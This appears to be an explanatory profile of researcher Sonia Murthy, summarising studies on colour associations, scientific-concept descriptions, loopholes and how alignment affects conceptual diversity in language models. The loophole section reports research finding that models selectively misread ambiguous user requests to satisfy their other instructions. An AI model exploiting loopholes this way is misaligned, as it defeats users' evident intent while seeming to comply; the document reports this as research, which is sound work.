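# Sonia K. Murthy: education, research and career from Princeton to Harvard's Kempner Institute

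## Who is Sonia Murthy, and what has the career been so far?

Sonia K. Murthy is a PhD student in computer science at Harvard University who studies how people and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent concepts and use language. Murthy studies these programs with methods from computational cognitive science, in which researchers build mathematical and computer models of the mind and test them against human behaviour. Before Harvard, Murthy earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton University and held a research post at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit institute in Seattle. Murthy also belonged to the first group of graduate fellows at Harvard's Kempner Institute, a centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence.

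Murthy's career is at an early stage, and most public information about it comes from short biographies, fellowship announcements and Murthy's papers. The order of events is fairly clear, but several dates are missing.

### The field and its terms

Murthy started out in Princeton's Computational Cognitive Science Lab, which the psychologist Tom Griffiths directs. The lab studies the mathematical foundations of human cognition, according to Princeton University's *Tom Griffiths*. Computational cognitive scientists treat thinking as solving problems, such as predicting what will happen next, working out what causes what and dividing objects into categories. People do these things so easily that the difficulty only shows when someone tries to program a computer to do the same. Griffiths starts by identifying the computational problem. A researcher can then ask how a good solution would behave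 and compare that with what people do.

Much of this work relies on cognitive models, which are formal models of how people reach a judgement or choice, with parameters that a researcher can estimate from behaviour. In a standard example from outside Murthy's own work, a person values an amount *A* that arrives after a delay *D* at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Someone who finds $50 today exactly as good as $100 in ten weeks must have a *k* of 0.1 per week, since 100/(1 + 0.1 × 10) is 50. The formula then predicts that the same person will value $100 in thirty weeks at $25, which an experimenter can test. If the prediction holds, researchers can use *k* to compare impatience between people; otherwise, something in the model is wrong.

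The same approach works for conversation, where a speaker may want to be both truthful and kind. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a 2026 paper by Murthy and six co-authors, uses a model whose parameters are the weights a speaker gives to such competing goals.

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and that people then use to answer questions, converse and act. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a page from the research group EleutherAI, describes the two typical stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from a large and varied body of text. This gives it broad abilities but no particular tendency to be helpful, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it can chat or follow instructions.

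Alignment, in the sense relevant to Murthy's papers, is the part of this later training that uses preference judgements to make the model's answers fit what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the classic method, developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI system makes the comparisons.

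On its page, EleutherAI uses "alignment" and "instruction tuning" as two names for the whole second stage of training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) distinguish the two in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, where they compare models that have had RLHF or RLAIF with versions that have had only pre-training or instruction tuning. The narrower sense of "alignment" is the useful one for following Murthy's research, which is about the effects of preference training in particular.

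Someone who studies human concepts has a fairly practical reason to study language models, because other researchers have proposed using them in place of human participants. Murthy and colleagues describe a growing interest in having language models generate the answers that would otherwise come from polls, user studies and behavioural experiments. This would save a great deal of effort if it worked. But people differ in how they think about the same thing, and a hundred simulated participants who all reflect one average view are a poor substitute for a hundred people. Finding out whether a model can reproduce that variety requires good data on how people's concepts differ.

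Murthy and colleagues also suggest that future work might use the models to learn about people. Researchers might, for instance, give models something corresponding to differences in working memory and use them to test theories of why individuals think differently. But Murthy and colleagues note that the validity of language models as stand-ins for human subjects is still disputed.

### Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI

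Murthy's first degree is a BA in Intelligent Systems from Princeton, according to *Sonia Murthy*, a speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. The biography doesn't give a year for the degree, but Murthy's thesis, on the colors people associate with words, dates from 2020. Underline lists Murthy's interests at the time as computational models of cognition, multimodal associations (links between different kinds of experience, such as a word and a color) and knowledge representation (how a mind or a machine stores what it knows), particularly in relation to language. Murthy's interest in human concepts came first, and the work on language models developed alongside it.

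Murthy worked in Griffiths's lab at Princeton and apparently continued there after graduating. Underline describes Murthy as holding a post at the Allen Institute for AI and adds that Murthy "also works with" the Princeton lab. The lab now lists Murthy among its alumni and long-distance affiliates.

Murthy was a Predoctoral Young Investigator at the Allen Institute. A predoctoral post is a paid, fixed-term research job for someone who has a first degree and is considering a doctorate. The holder works on a team's projects under experienced researchers, and may leave with a publication or two and a better idea of whether research is worth another five or six years. Such jobs have become a common way into competitive PhD programmes, where research experience gives applicants an advantage.

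Murthy worked on the team behind Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for scientific papers. The work there included a system for describing scientific concepts to different readers. The exact dates of the appointment are uncertain, but it came after the Princeton degree and before the doctorate at Harvard, which Murthy had begun by autumn 2023.

### The doctorate at Harvard

That latest date comes from the Kempner Institute's first fellowship announcement, which named Murthy as one of 22 graduate fellows on 31 May 2023 (Kempner Institute, 2023). Eight of the fellows were about to start their doctorates, and fourteen had already started. The announcement does not list the two groups separately, so Murthy's first year could have been 2023–24 or earlier.

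Other evidence leans towards the earlier date but doesn't settle it. ML Anthology's *Murthy, Sonia Krishna*, an index of machine learning papers, lists a 2023 workshop paper on loopholes that Murthy wrote with the Harvard researchers Tomer Ullman and Elena Glassman, among others. The workshop was part of a conference that July, before an incoming student would have begun classes, but students sometimes start working with a future adviser before they enrol. A profile that was online in April 2026 calls Murthy a "fourth-year" student, but it is unclear when the profile was last updated, so it can't reliably establish the start year.

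Murthy's adviser, Ullman, is a psychologist rather than a computer scientist. Harvard University's *Tomer Ullman* lists him as Morris Kahn Associate Professor of Psychology and gives his subject as commonsense reasoning, especially intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. These are the everyday understandings of objects and people that let a child expect a dropped cup to fall, or guess why someone is walking towards the fridge. Ullman builds formal models of how children and adults acquire them. An older laboratory profile, *Tomer Ullman*, lists a first degree in cognitive science and physics from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2008, a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT in 2015 and three years of postdoctoral work at the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. It also includes the hope that an account of human learning would help people build more human-like AI.

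That background makes the pairing less surprising. Murthy had come from a lab with much the same outlook, and Ullman co-authored the 2023 loophole paper, the 2025 paper on conceptual diversity and the 2026 paper on value trade-offs.

Another regular collaborator is Jennifer Hu, who worked on both of the later papers. Hu studied language models at the Kempner Institute as part of one of its first two cohorts of research fellows, and has since left for a faculty position, according to the institute's farewell article. Murthy has also published without Ullman or Hu. *Priors in Time*, a 2026 paper listed in ML Anthology, has thirteen authors and is about the assumptions built into methods for interpreting language models.

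### The Kempner Institute and the fellowships

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence described its "bold premise" in its 2023 announcement, which said that the study of brains and the study of AI depend on each other. On this view, the next generation of AI will need the principles that allow brains to reason quickly and flexibly, and theories that researchers develop for AI will help explain how brains do it. The premise is a bet, and plenty of AI progress has come from people who paid little attention to brains. Still, the institute is a very close fit for a student like Murthy, who applies models of human cognition to language models.

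The 22 fellows of 2023 came from nine PhD programmes, including computer science, neuroscience, psychology, biophysics, bioengineering, and speech and hearing. The institute offered them mentorship, the use of its computers and funding through the sixth year of graduate school.

Later cohorts have had different terms. The Kempner Institute announced its 2026 fellowships with funding only through the fourth year. The institute's *Graduate Fellowship* gives the current terms in more detail. The award covers a stipend, tuition, health insurance and fees for four years, and students who receive it in their first year may be able to renew it for two more. Fellows must present their research, meet a mentor from the institute and submit a progress report every year, and they may have to attend events as often as monthly. Some of these details may not have applied to Murthy's cohort.

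Besides money, the fellowship gives a student some independence. In American science departments, a doctoral student's pay often comes from the adviser's research grants, so the student's project has to fit the grant's purpose. Kempner fellows direct their own projects, may have more than one adviser, and do not depend on any adviser's funding. That probably matters more for Murthy than for most, since a computer science student with an adviser in psychology could easily end up without funding from either department.

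Running large language models takes specialised processors called GPUs, and altering their training takes many of them. MGHPCC's *The Kempner Institute Unlocking Intelligence*, from the Massachusetts data centre that houses the institute's cluster, counted 568 GPUs before an expansion due in early 2026, which was to bring the total to 1,104. Few university students have access to anything near that number. Without such hardware, a researcher can still put questions to a commercial chatbot, but is much less able to compare versions of a model from different points in its training.

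Murthy has also received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds basic research across most of the sciences. Under the current terms in NSF's *Information for Applicants*, fellows have five years to use three years of support. Each year of support includes a $37,000 stipend for the student and $16,000 for the university to cover tuition and compulsory fees, for a total of $159,000 over the three years. Fellows owe no service afterwards. The year of Murthy's award is unclear, and the amounts may have been different then.

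Under the Kempner's present rules, its money tops up outside fellowships only to the stipend rate that the student's own programme sets. A student who holds both fellowships therefore does not receive two full stipends, and the second award mainly adds security.

### Position in late 2026

The best evidence for Murthy's current position is about a year old. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) lists Murthy's affiliations as Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences and the Kempner Institute. Murthy's Bluesky profile, as it appeared in November 2025, also described Murthy as a computer science PhD student and Kempner graduate fellow interested in "language, cognition, and ai" (Murthy, 2025). In October 2025, the institute published *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025), about the research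 that became the 2026 paper. There is no clear sign of a finished doctorate or a new employer since then, so "PhD student at Harvard" is still the safest description, although a recent change could easily have gone unannounced.

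## What did Murthy study at Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI?

After leaving Princeton, Murthy kept working on the subject of the 2020 thesis, the colors people associate with words. *Shades of confusion* (Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) used colors to study how people cope when a word means different things to different people. The journal *Cognition* published the paper in 2022. By then Murthy was at the Allen Institute and was lead author on a more practical project about describing scientific concepts.

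Murthy, Robert Hawkins and Griffiths all helped design the color study. Murthy and Hawkins, who was then also at Princeton, ran the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the text, and Griffiths commented on it. Hawkins studies how people settle on shared ways of referring to things. He had earlier worked with other colleagues on how people describe colors in context, and on why speakers often give more detail than a listener needs. He and Griffiths had also worked together on a theory of how conventions form between partners and across whole communities. That is one of the theories behind the color experiments, so both had some stake in the result.

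### Lexical uncertainty

A psychologist, a doctor and a lawyer each mean something different by the word "trial" at work. Some recent theories of communication propose that speakers allow for such differences through lexical uncertainty, a probability distribution over the mental dictionaries a partner might be using. If speakers instead had fixed dictionaries and assumed that everyone else had the same one, they would often misunderstand each other without noticing.

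In the formal version, a dictionary is a table with a row for each word and a column for each meaning, and each entry is 1 if the word has that meaning and 0 if it doesn't. Two words and two meanings give four entries, so there are 16 possible tables. Someone who is certain how a partner uses the words puts all the probability on one table, while someone with no idea gives each table a probability of 1/16. Most real cases fall in between. A speaker can be nearly sure that a stranger means the usual thing by "dog" but much less sure about a piece of jargon.

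This is hard to measure in ordinary language, because people can describe the same thing in so many ways that most descriptions appear only once in a data set. Murthy and colleagues therefore used 88 color chips in place of words, and concepts such as *lemon* and *fairness* as the meanings. They named a concept, asked which color the person most associated with it, and treated the answer as one draw from that person's distribution of colors for the concept. Asking one person about every pairing of the 200 concepts with the 88 chips would have taken 17,600 questions.

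Another advantage of colors is that researchers can measure how far apart two answers are. The measure here is ΔE, the distance between two colors in a color space adjusted to match human vision. People can't tell two colors apart when ΔE is below 1, and extremely different colors have a ΔE close to 100.

### One association or many?

For the first experiment, Murthy and colleagues recruited 733 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 485. They excluded people who failed attention checks, clicked carelessly or showed signs of color blindness, but their counts for these reasons add up to only 199 of the 248 exclusions.

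The 200 concepts were half concrete and half abstract. Each participant chose a color for each of 40 concepts, then went through all 40 again. Internal variability is the average ΔE between the two colors the same person chose for a concept. Population variability is the average ΔE between the colors different people chose for it.

Comparing the two measures can separate several accounts of what people have in their heads. Perhaps each person has a single fixed association for a concept, and any change between the first and second answer is only imprecise clicking. In that case the change should be about the same size for every concept. If people have a distribution instead, their own answers should move around more for some concepts than for others. Whether the whole population shares the same associations is a separate matter, and the four combinations predict different patterns:

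| What each person has | The population | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed association | Uniform | Both measures are small for every concept |
| One fixed association | Varied | Population variability differs between concepts, and internal variability doesn't |
| A distribution | Uniform | The two measures are equal for each concept |
| A distribution | Varied | The two measures rise together, and internal variability is lower |

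The results fit the last row. The correlation between internal and population variability was 0.81, so people were mostly inconsistent about the same concepts that they disagreed on with each other. Internal variability was lower than population variability overall, which suggests that people have somewhat different distributions.

The evidence for distributions is stronger than the evidence for differences between people. Some participants may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Murthy and colleagues point out that this would have made a fixed association look more likely, which works against their conclusion. But it would also have lowered internal variability and made people look more different from each other than they are. Murthy and colleagues think repeated answers are unlikely to have mattered much, since participants saw so many other words in between. Differences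 between computer screens could also have exaggerated the differences between people, because each person used the same screen both times and other people used other screens. It would be very surprising if everyone had the same associations with *fairness*, but how much people differ is uncertain.

"Distribution" may also suggest something more elaborate than the data require. Two answers per person are far too few to reconstruct any one person's distribution. Someone who has no real color association with *fairness* and picks at random both times would also count as having a very flat distribution.

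Abstract concepts generally had more variable colors than concrete ones, with exceptions such as *anger*, which people quite reliably associate with red. Murthy and colleagues found concreteness too rough a guide, so they used the measured color variability to choose words for their second experiment.

In the second round, they also asked participants how strongly they expected other people to share their choice. Across concepts, the correlation between expected and actual agreement was 0.88. People apparently know that nearly everyone will pick yellow for *lemon* and that choices for *fairness* will vary widely. The correlation shows that people can tell contentious concepts from uncontentious ones, but not whether someone with an unusual color for *lemon* knows that it is unusual. Murthy and colleagues say that people might get these judgements right without thinking about others at all,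 if their own distributions have come to resemble everyone else's.

### A guessing game with colors

The second experiment tested whether this matters when people try to communicate. It used a game a bit like Pictionary, and the analysis covered 107 pairs of players. Both players saw the same four words and all 88 chips, but only the speaker knew which word was the target. The speaker sent one chip, the listener guessed a word, and both found out whether the guess was right. Each correct answer earned a bonus of three cents. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time.

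Each pair played with four words whose colors people mostly agree on and four whose colors vary from person to person. Murthy and colleagues chose the words in each group so that their usual colors overlapped as little as possible, since a yellow chip wouldn't show which word was meant if two of the four suggested yellow. The pairs went through all eight words six times and swapped roles after each round.

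Over six rounds, pairs' accuracy rose from about 54% to 78% for words with variable associations and from about 67% to 91% for words with shared associations. Accuracy improved by about 24 percentage points for both kinds of word, so the 13-point gap between them did not close.

To test whether players had improved just by getting used to the game, Murthy and colleagues asked each player for color associations before and after playing, including for eight words that never appeared in the game. Partners' colors moved much closer together for the words in the game but stayed about as far apart for the other eight, so the pairs had formed conventions about particular words.

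The player who spoke first had more influence on these conventions. That player had only their own associations to go on, but the second speaker had already seen which colors the first one used. The second speaker moved further from their original choices and ended up closer to their partner's starting point than to their own.

The implications for ordinary language are less clear. Murthy and colleagues argue that chips and words are more alike than they seem, because speakers have a limited stock of words for a continuous range of meanings, much as the players had 88 chips for a continuous range of colors. But the chips were laid out by similarity, so players could see which messages were close to each other, whereas the spelling of two words doesn't show that they are close in meaning. Players also learned the right answer after every guess. People in conversation rarely get such clear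 feedback and can misunderstand each other for some time.

The experiments support the idea that people can have uncertain associations, know roughly where others will disagree, and adjust to a partner quickly. They don't show that people handle the meaning of "trial" or "justice" in the same way, or that the adjustment lasts. Murthy and colleagues suggest that players may have learned something about their partner, or that recent examples came to mind more easily, and both could be true. All the participants in the first experiment were in one country, and associations with abstract words may differ more between cultures. Murthy later used the data from that experiment as a human comparison for language models.

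### Explaining scientific terms with ACCoRD

Murthy's main project at the Allen Institute addressed the similar problem that scientific papers are full of terms that their intended readers are expected to know but other readers get stuck on. Earlier systems that looked up or wrote definitions gave everyone the same "best" one. In *ACCoRD* (Automatic Comparison of Concepts with Relational Descriptions), Murthy, Lo and colleagues (2022) proposed giving several descriptions instead, each comparing the new concept with a different one that the reader might already know.

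The senior researchers on the project included Doug Downey and Daniel Weld, computer scientists who also had posts at Northwestern University and the University of Washington. Downey had been working on automatic definitions since at least 2017. Weld had helped develop a reading tool that shows the definition of a term or symbol where it appears in the text. Hope, Downey, Weld and colleagues (2022) set out the larger programme in *A Computational Inflection for Scientific Discovery*. Because people's capacity to read does not grow with the scientific literature, they want tools that start from what a particular researcher knows and is trying to do.

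The ACCoRD paper uses the example of MultiRC, a set of short passages and questions for testing how well AI systems read. One description says that MultiRC "is like MCTest, except MultiRC doesn't assume exactly one correct answer," which helps mainly readers who know MCTest. Another compares it with SQuAD, a different reading test, and explains that MultiRC deliberately includes questions that require reasoning across several sentences. With both descriptions, a reader who has heard of only MCTest or only SQuAD still gets some help.

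ACCoRD produces such descriptions in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model trained on scientific text searches papers for passages of one or two sentences that describe the target concept in terms of another concept. A second version of the model labels the relation between the two: one may be a kind of the other, similar to it, part of it or used for it.
2. **Generate.** GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, turns each passage into a short description that makes sense by itself. Its instructions include five worked examples of the same relation. Simple rules then remove obvious failures, such as descriptions that mention "our work" or mistake an author's name for a concept.
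3. **Select.** For each relation, the system keeps the comparison concepts that come up most often, on the theory that popular comparisons are more helpful. It then picks one description for each, using the passage that the extraction model was most confident about.

To train and test the system, Murthy and colleagues built a corpus from 698 computer science papers, with 1,275 labelled passages and 1,787 descriptions written by expert annotators. On passages held out for testing, the extraction model scored 0.624 on F1, which combines the share of relevant passages a system finds with the share of its selections that are relevant. That was better than the 0.484 it would have scored by labelling every passage as a description, but the model still made many mistakes.

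The literature did contain a lot of variety. For each of 150 popular concepts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, the system found an average of 15 different concepts in descriptions of the form "X is a kind of Y" and 11 in comparisons.

### What readers wanted

Murthy and colleagues tested the output on 22 people with computer science degrees and some knowledge of natural language processing. For each of 20 concepts, participants compared three sets of six descriptions and chose the most helpful set. A median of 10 participants per concept chose the full system's output, compared with 7.5 for descriptions generated without the selection step and 4 for the original passages. Participants clearly preferred the short rewritten descriptions to the original passages, but the advantage of the selection step is less certain because the confidence intervals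 overlap.

Participants then judged the full system's six descriptions of each concept one at a time, and on average they wanted to see 3.41 of them. Murthy and colleagues conclude that people prefer several descriptions to a single best one, which goes a little beyond what they tested. Participants never had to choose between one description and several, and they could say yes to a third or fourth without giving anything up, so someone who wanted four might still have had a clear favourite.

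People agreed little about which descriptions they wanted. Murthy and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. It averaged 0.06. They also report that, on average, only 34% of users wanted the most popular description of a concept. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If people want 3.41 descriptions out of 6, the average description is wanted by 57% of them, and the most popular one can't be wanted by fewer. The low kappa doesn't depend on the 34% figure.

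Part of the disagreement may come from how much people already know. Agreement was lowest for the concepts that participants found least familiar. But when Murthy and colleagues split participants into more and less expert groups for each concept, agreement did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant thought comparisons would help most with unfamiliar concepts, while another thought they would help more once the reader had some background knowledge.

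In the preprint of May 2022, Murthy and colleagues examined 100 of the system's outputs and found at least one error in 48% of them. The most common kind, in 24%, was a description that misrepresented its source. For example, one source passage said that statistical machine translation, an older method, had helped popularize automatic translation, but the system also credited neural machine translation. Another 15% were technically correct but unhelpful. The system described beam search, a general method for searching through many possible answers, as a way of searching an environment in the first person, because the source paper was about navigation. The version published that December keeps the breakdown by type of error but omits the 48% total.

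Such error rates were not unusual then. In *Generating Scientific Definitions with Controllable Complexity*, August, Reinecke and Smith (2022) tested several ways of making scientific definitions simpler or more technical. At least one of their two annotators found a factual error in 60% of the results, or 38% with the best method. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and nobody building ACCoRD today would use it. The finding that readers want different explanations is likely to last longer because it is mainly about the readers.

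ACCoRD chose comparisons by how common they were in the literature, so everyone who looked up MultiRC would get the same set. Hope and colleagues, however, describe the system as taking a list of concepts from papers the user has written or read and explaining new concepts through those. That sounds closer to *Towards Personalized Descriptions of Scientific Concepts*, a 2021 workshop paper by Murthy, Daniel King, Tom Hope, Weld and Downey. August and colleagues cite the paper as an example of a method that works well when a system has a profile of the reader, but add that many settings lack one. A newcomer to an online science forum, for instance, has no publications to draw on.

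The ACCoRD paper thanks Elena Glassman, later Murthy's co-author at Harvard, for comments on the demonstration. Other researchers have continued with personalization. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, addresses an earlier step in the process, working out which terms a particular researcher needs explained.

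## What did the first Harvard studies find about language models?

Murthy's first Harvard paper was about loopholes, which people use when they comply with the wording of a request but not its intent. For example, a father says there will be no dessert until his child eats some beans, so the child eats two beans and asks for a cookie. The child has to understand the father's intent in order to get around it, so loopholes are a good test of pragmatics, or how people convey and infer meaning beyond the literal words.

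Murthy joined a project on loophole behavior that Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist at MIT, was already working on with Ullman and Elena Glassman, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) treated loophole behavior as a way to study both value alignment and how people learn meanings. With Kiera Parece from Harvard's psychology department, the group then extended the work to language models. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) compared the models with children in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and a related paper followed in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

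### Loopholes in children and models

The study used 12 short stories based on parents' reports about their children. In one, a father tells Matteo "no more computer tonight," and Matteo switches from the laptop to a tablet.

In the first task, 78 children aged about four to ten judged how much trouble the child in each story would get into for obeying, disobeying or using a loophole. They expected a loophole to bring slightly less trouble than open disobedience (about 0.39 points lower on a four-point scale) and much more than compliance (1.82 points higher). The larger models, including GPT-3 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5, ranked the three behaviours similarly. The smaller models mostly did not distinguish between them.

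The second task was to invent a loophole. Sixty children aged five to nine helped story characters be "a little tricky," and 45% of their 357 answers were real loopholes. The share rose with age, and eight- and nine-year-olds gave loopholes more often than any other kind of answer. The best models did about as well as the youngest children. Many of these models' failed attempts had the character hide something or pretend, which is deceptive but doesn't satisfy the wording of the request.

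Murthy and colleagues suggest that judging loopholes and producing them may depend on separate abilities. That's plausible, but choosing one of four ratings is also easier than inventing a story. The comparison with children was also slightly uneven, because children heard an explanation of why each example was a loophole and the models didn't. The explanations were left out because some models could only take short prompts, and because they had made the models' answers less coherent in early trials. Two of the researchers sorted the models' answers by hand and at first agreed on only 62.8%, largely because so many of the answers were confused.

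All of these models are now very old, but the paper's warning about word choice has lasted better. AI researchers have many examples of systems that achieve a stated goal in a way nobody wanted, and people often call this cheating. Murthy and colleagues object to that word because such a system hasn't understood the intended goal and chosen to avoid it.

Later evidence makes the distinction harder to apply. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) builds on the 2023 work but tests what models do when their own instructions conflict with a user's request. For example, when a user asks for "some" of something, clearly meaning more than one, the model may give exactly one. The models misread ambiguous requests selectively, in ways that suited their other instructions. Behaviour alone can't prove that a model worked out the intended meaning first, but a badly specified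 goal no longer fully explains the results.

### Simulating a population

For the next project, Murthy returned to the color data from Princeton. The third author, with Murthy and Ullman, was Jennifer Hu, who had come to the Kempner Institute in 2023 after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT. Hu's CV lists a summer internship at the Allen Institute for AI in 2022. Hu uses theories of the human mind to study AI models and uses the models to test new theories about people. The Kempner Institute announced that Hu would join Johns Hopkins University as an assistant professor of cognitive science in July 2025, and TEDxNewEngland's *Jennifer Hu* lists Hu in that post.

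Murthy and colleagues published *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* at the language technology conference NAACL in April 2025. The paper is about conceptual diversity, which is variation in how individuals represent a concept, as distinct from random variation in their answers. A model can give many different answers without simulating different people, because the answers may all come from one distribution.

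Murthy and colleagues chose two tasks for which they had human data. In the first, they asked models for the color most associated with each of 199 words. The models replied with six-character HEX codes, which web designers use to specify colors, rather than choosing a color chip. Each simulated participant answered twice per word, as the human participants had.

The second task, from a 2023 study by Louis Martí, Celeste Kidd and colleagues, is to judge which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. It covers ten common animals and ten US politicians. Each is compared with every pair of the other nine in its category, for 36 questions each.

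The models came in five pairs, all with 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one model had received RLHF or RLAIF, the two kinds of preference training, and the other served as a comparison:

| Base model | Non-aligned | Aligned | Preferences from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Openchat | Starling | AI |
| Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI |
| Gemma | Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI |
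| Llama 2 | Llama 2 itself | Llama-Chat | Humans |
| Llama 2 | Tulu | Tulu-DPO | AI |

Murthy and colleagues tried two common methods of getting different "people" out of one model. One is to raise the temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose improbable words. They used each model family's default, then 1.5 and 2.0. The other is to put text before the question. In the persona condition, this text gave the model a race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. The controls were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, similar sentences with the words shuffled, and no added text.

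### Measuring differences between individuals

For colors, the diversity score compares each participant's internal variability with the population variability, both in ΔE as in the Princeton study. For each word, with *S* participants, the score is:

(1/*S*) × the sum over participants of |internal ΔE − population ΔE| / √2

Suppose a participant's two colors for a word are 20 apart, while colors from different participants are 40 apart. Dividing the difference of 20 by √2 gives about 14.1. On a graph with population variability on the horizontal axis and internal variability on the vertical, this is the shortest distance from that participant's point to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The points for a uniform population should lie around the diagonal.

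Part of any score comes from chance, though. Suppose everyone has the same associations and different participants' colors are 20 apart on average. One participant happens to pick the same color twice, and another happens to pick two colors 40 apart. Their internal variability averages 20, as it should in a uniform population, but the formula ignores the direction of each difference, so each of them still contributes 14.1. As a result, a uniform population with scattered answers will score higher than one with consistent answers.

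This matters more for the size of the gap between humans and models than for whether there is one. Murthy and colleagues also plotted internal variability against population variability. The models' points lie close to the diagonal in every condition, while most of the human points fall below it.

For the similarity task, they used a clustering method called a Chinese restaurant process. It is named after an imagined restaurant where customers enter one by one and either join an occupied table, more often a busy one, or start a new one. Here the customers are participants and the tables are versions of a concept. Two people whose answers about finches have similar patterns probably belong at one table, and someone with a very different pattern may need another. The method initially treats a small number of tables as more likely and adds more only if the answers justify them. The diversity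 score is the estimated probability that the population has more than one version of the concept.

People scored 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The animal score is surprisingly high, since few people would expect to disagree with others about the meaning of a word like "finch".

### Results

The human diversity score on the color task was 15.82, and no model reached it. Alignment was associated with a lower score, with a regression coefficient of −0.495. If the coefficient is in the same units as the score, alignment lowered diversity by about half a point, or 3% of the human score. The effect was statistically significant, but alignment can explain only a small part of the gap between models and people.

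The coefficient for the similarity task was −0.079, a drop of about eight percentage points in the probability of multiple concepts, which is fairly large compared with human scores of 0.43 and 0.69. Most models fell short of people, but a few non-aligned ones reached the human baseline. The abstract's claim that no model reached human-like diversity is true only if a model has to reach it on both tasks.

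The Gemma pair was an exception. When Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature on the color task, the aligned version was no less diverse than the unaligned one. The pair also didn't fit the general pattern on the similarity task.

Neither way of simulating individuals worked well. Changing the text before the question increased color diversity more than raising the temperature did. However, irrelevant sentences and shuffled Wikipedia sentences increased it more than personas did, so it is doubtful that personas simulate individual people. Higher temperatures and irrelevant text also led to more invalid answers.

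In the similarity task, two randomly chosen people agreed about half the time. Simulated participants agreed about as often or less, so the models' answers did vary. But the clustering method found little sign of distinct groups, which suggests that most of the disagreement was noise.

With only a few exceptions, the models also failed to show more diversity for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may pay special attention to politics during alignment, but that can't be the whole explanation if non-aligned models failed too.

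For the word "skin," however, some models gave a wider range of answers than people, who mostly chose the lighter tones that might be expected from a Western sample.

### How much alignment explains

Murthy and colleagues interpret the results to mean that making a model safer by aligning its values may reduce the diversity of thought and opinion it can represent. They regard this diversity as another kind of safety. They urge caution about using models in place of human participants until researchers find ways to produce meaningful diversity.

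The advice about participants follows fairly directly from the results. The wider trade-off is more speculative, because color associations and judgements about animals are very different from opinions. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple, their models were small, and their tests were entirely in English. The human data came from participants in the United States or from US-based researchers.

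The evidence on RLHF is also limited because Murthy and colleagues dropped models that gave invalid answers at least 70% of the time. This removed Tulu from the color task and Llama 2 from both tasks. Llama 2 was the non-aligned model in the only pair that tested human preferences. The three pairs that remained complete on the color task all used AI preferences, so the study is mainly evidence about RLAIF.

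Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, give a more reassuring account of alignment. They compared models' answers before and after alignment on two sets of open-ended questions, including controversial ones such as whether someone can inherit a trait. The aligned models' answers were more alike, but they were also much longer, and one answer often covered points that the original model made only over several attempts. On the controversial questions, average length rose from 37 words to 412. The content that the aligned answers left out was usually unhelpful.

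Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and aggregation largely explain the apparent loss of diversity. The aligned model drops poor answers and combines good ones, so its answers differ less from one another but each covers more. The researchers call this a shift from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism, in which a single response presents a range of reasonable views.

Lake and colleagues ask whether useful information disappears, while Murthy and colleagues ask whether simulated individuals differ. A color answer contains one HEX code, so a model can't combine several views in it, and quality control can't separate good answers from bad because "fairness" has no correct color. Lake and colleagues describe diversity in subjective answers related to identity as a different notion, which they didn't study. Both findings can hold for the same model. Someone asking about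 a controversy is probably better off with an answer that covers both sides, but a pollster who gets that answer from every simulated voter learns nothing about how opinion is divided.

In later work, Lake and colleagues' explanation worked very well for some tasks and poorly for others. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. On tasks with checkable answers, they separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. Lost variety among correct answers made up 83% of the total loss on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on one programming test.

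Results from Karouzos and colleagues also make it harder to blame preference training in particular. In one line of Olmo models, fine-tuning on example answers removed 62% of the original diversity, and the preference training that followed removed only another 4%. In another line, trained on more varied examples, the figures were 38% and 23%. Most of Murthy's non-aligned models had already been through instruction tuning, so they may have lost a good deal of diversity before the comparison. Paired models could also differ in the examples they learned from, so the −0.495 is difficult to attribute to alignment alone.

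*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that models without instruction tuning predicted people's answers better than instruction-tuned models on questions where people disagreed, but worse where people mostly agreed.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Murthy's two tests on newer models, but several other studies are relevant to whether the problem was limited to small, old ones.

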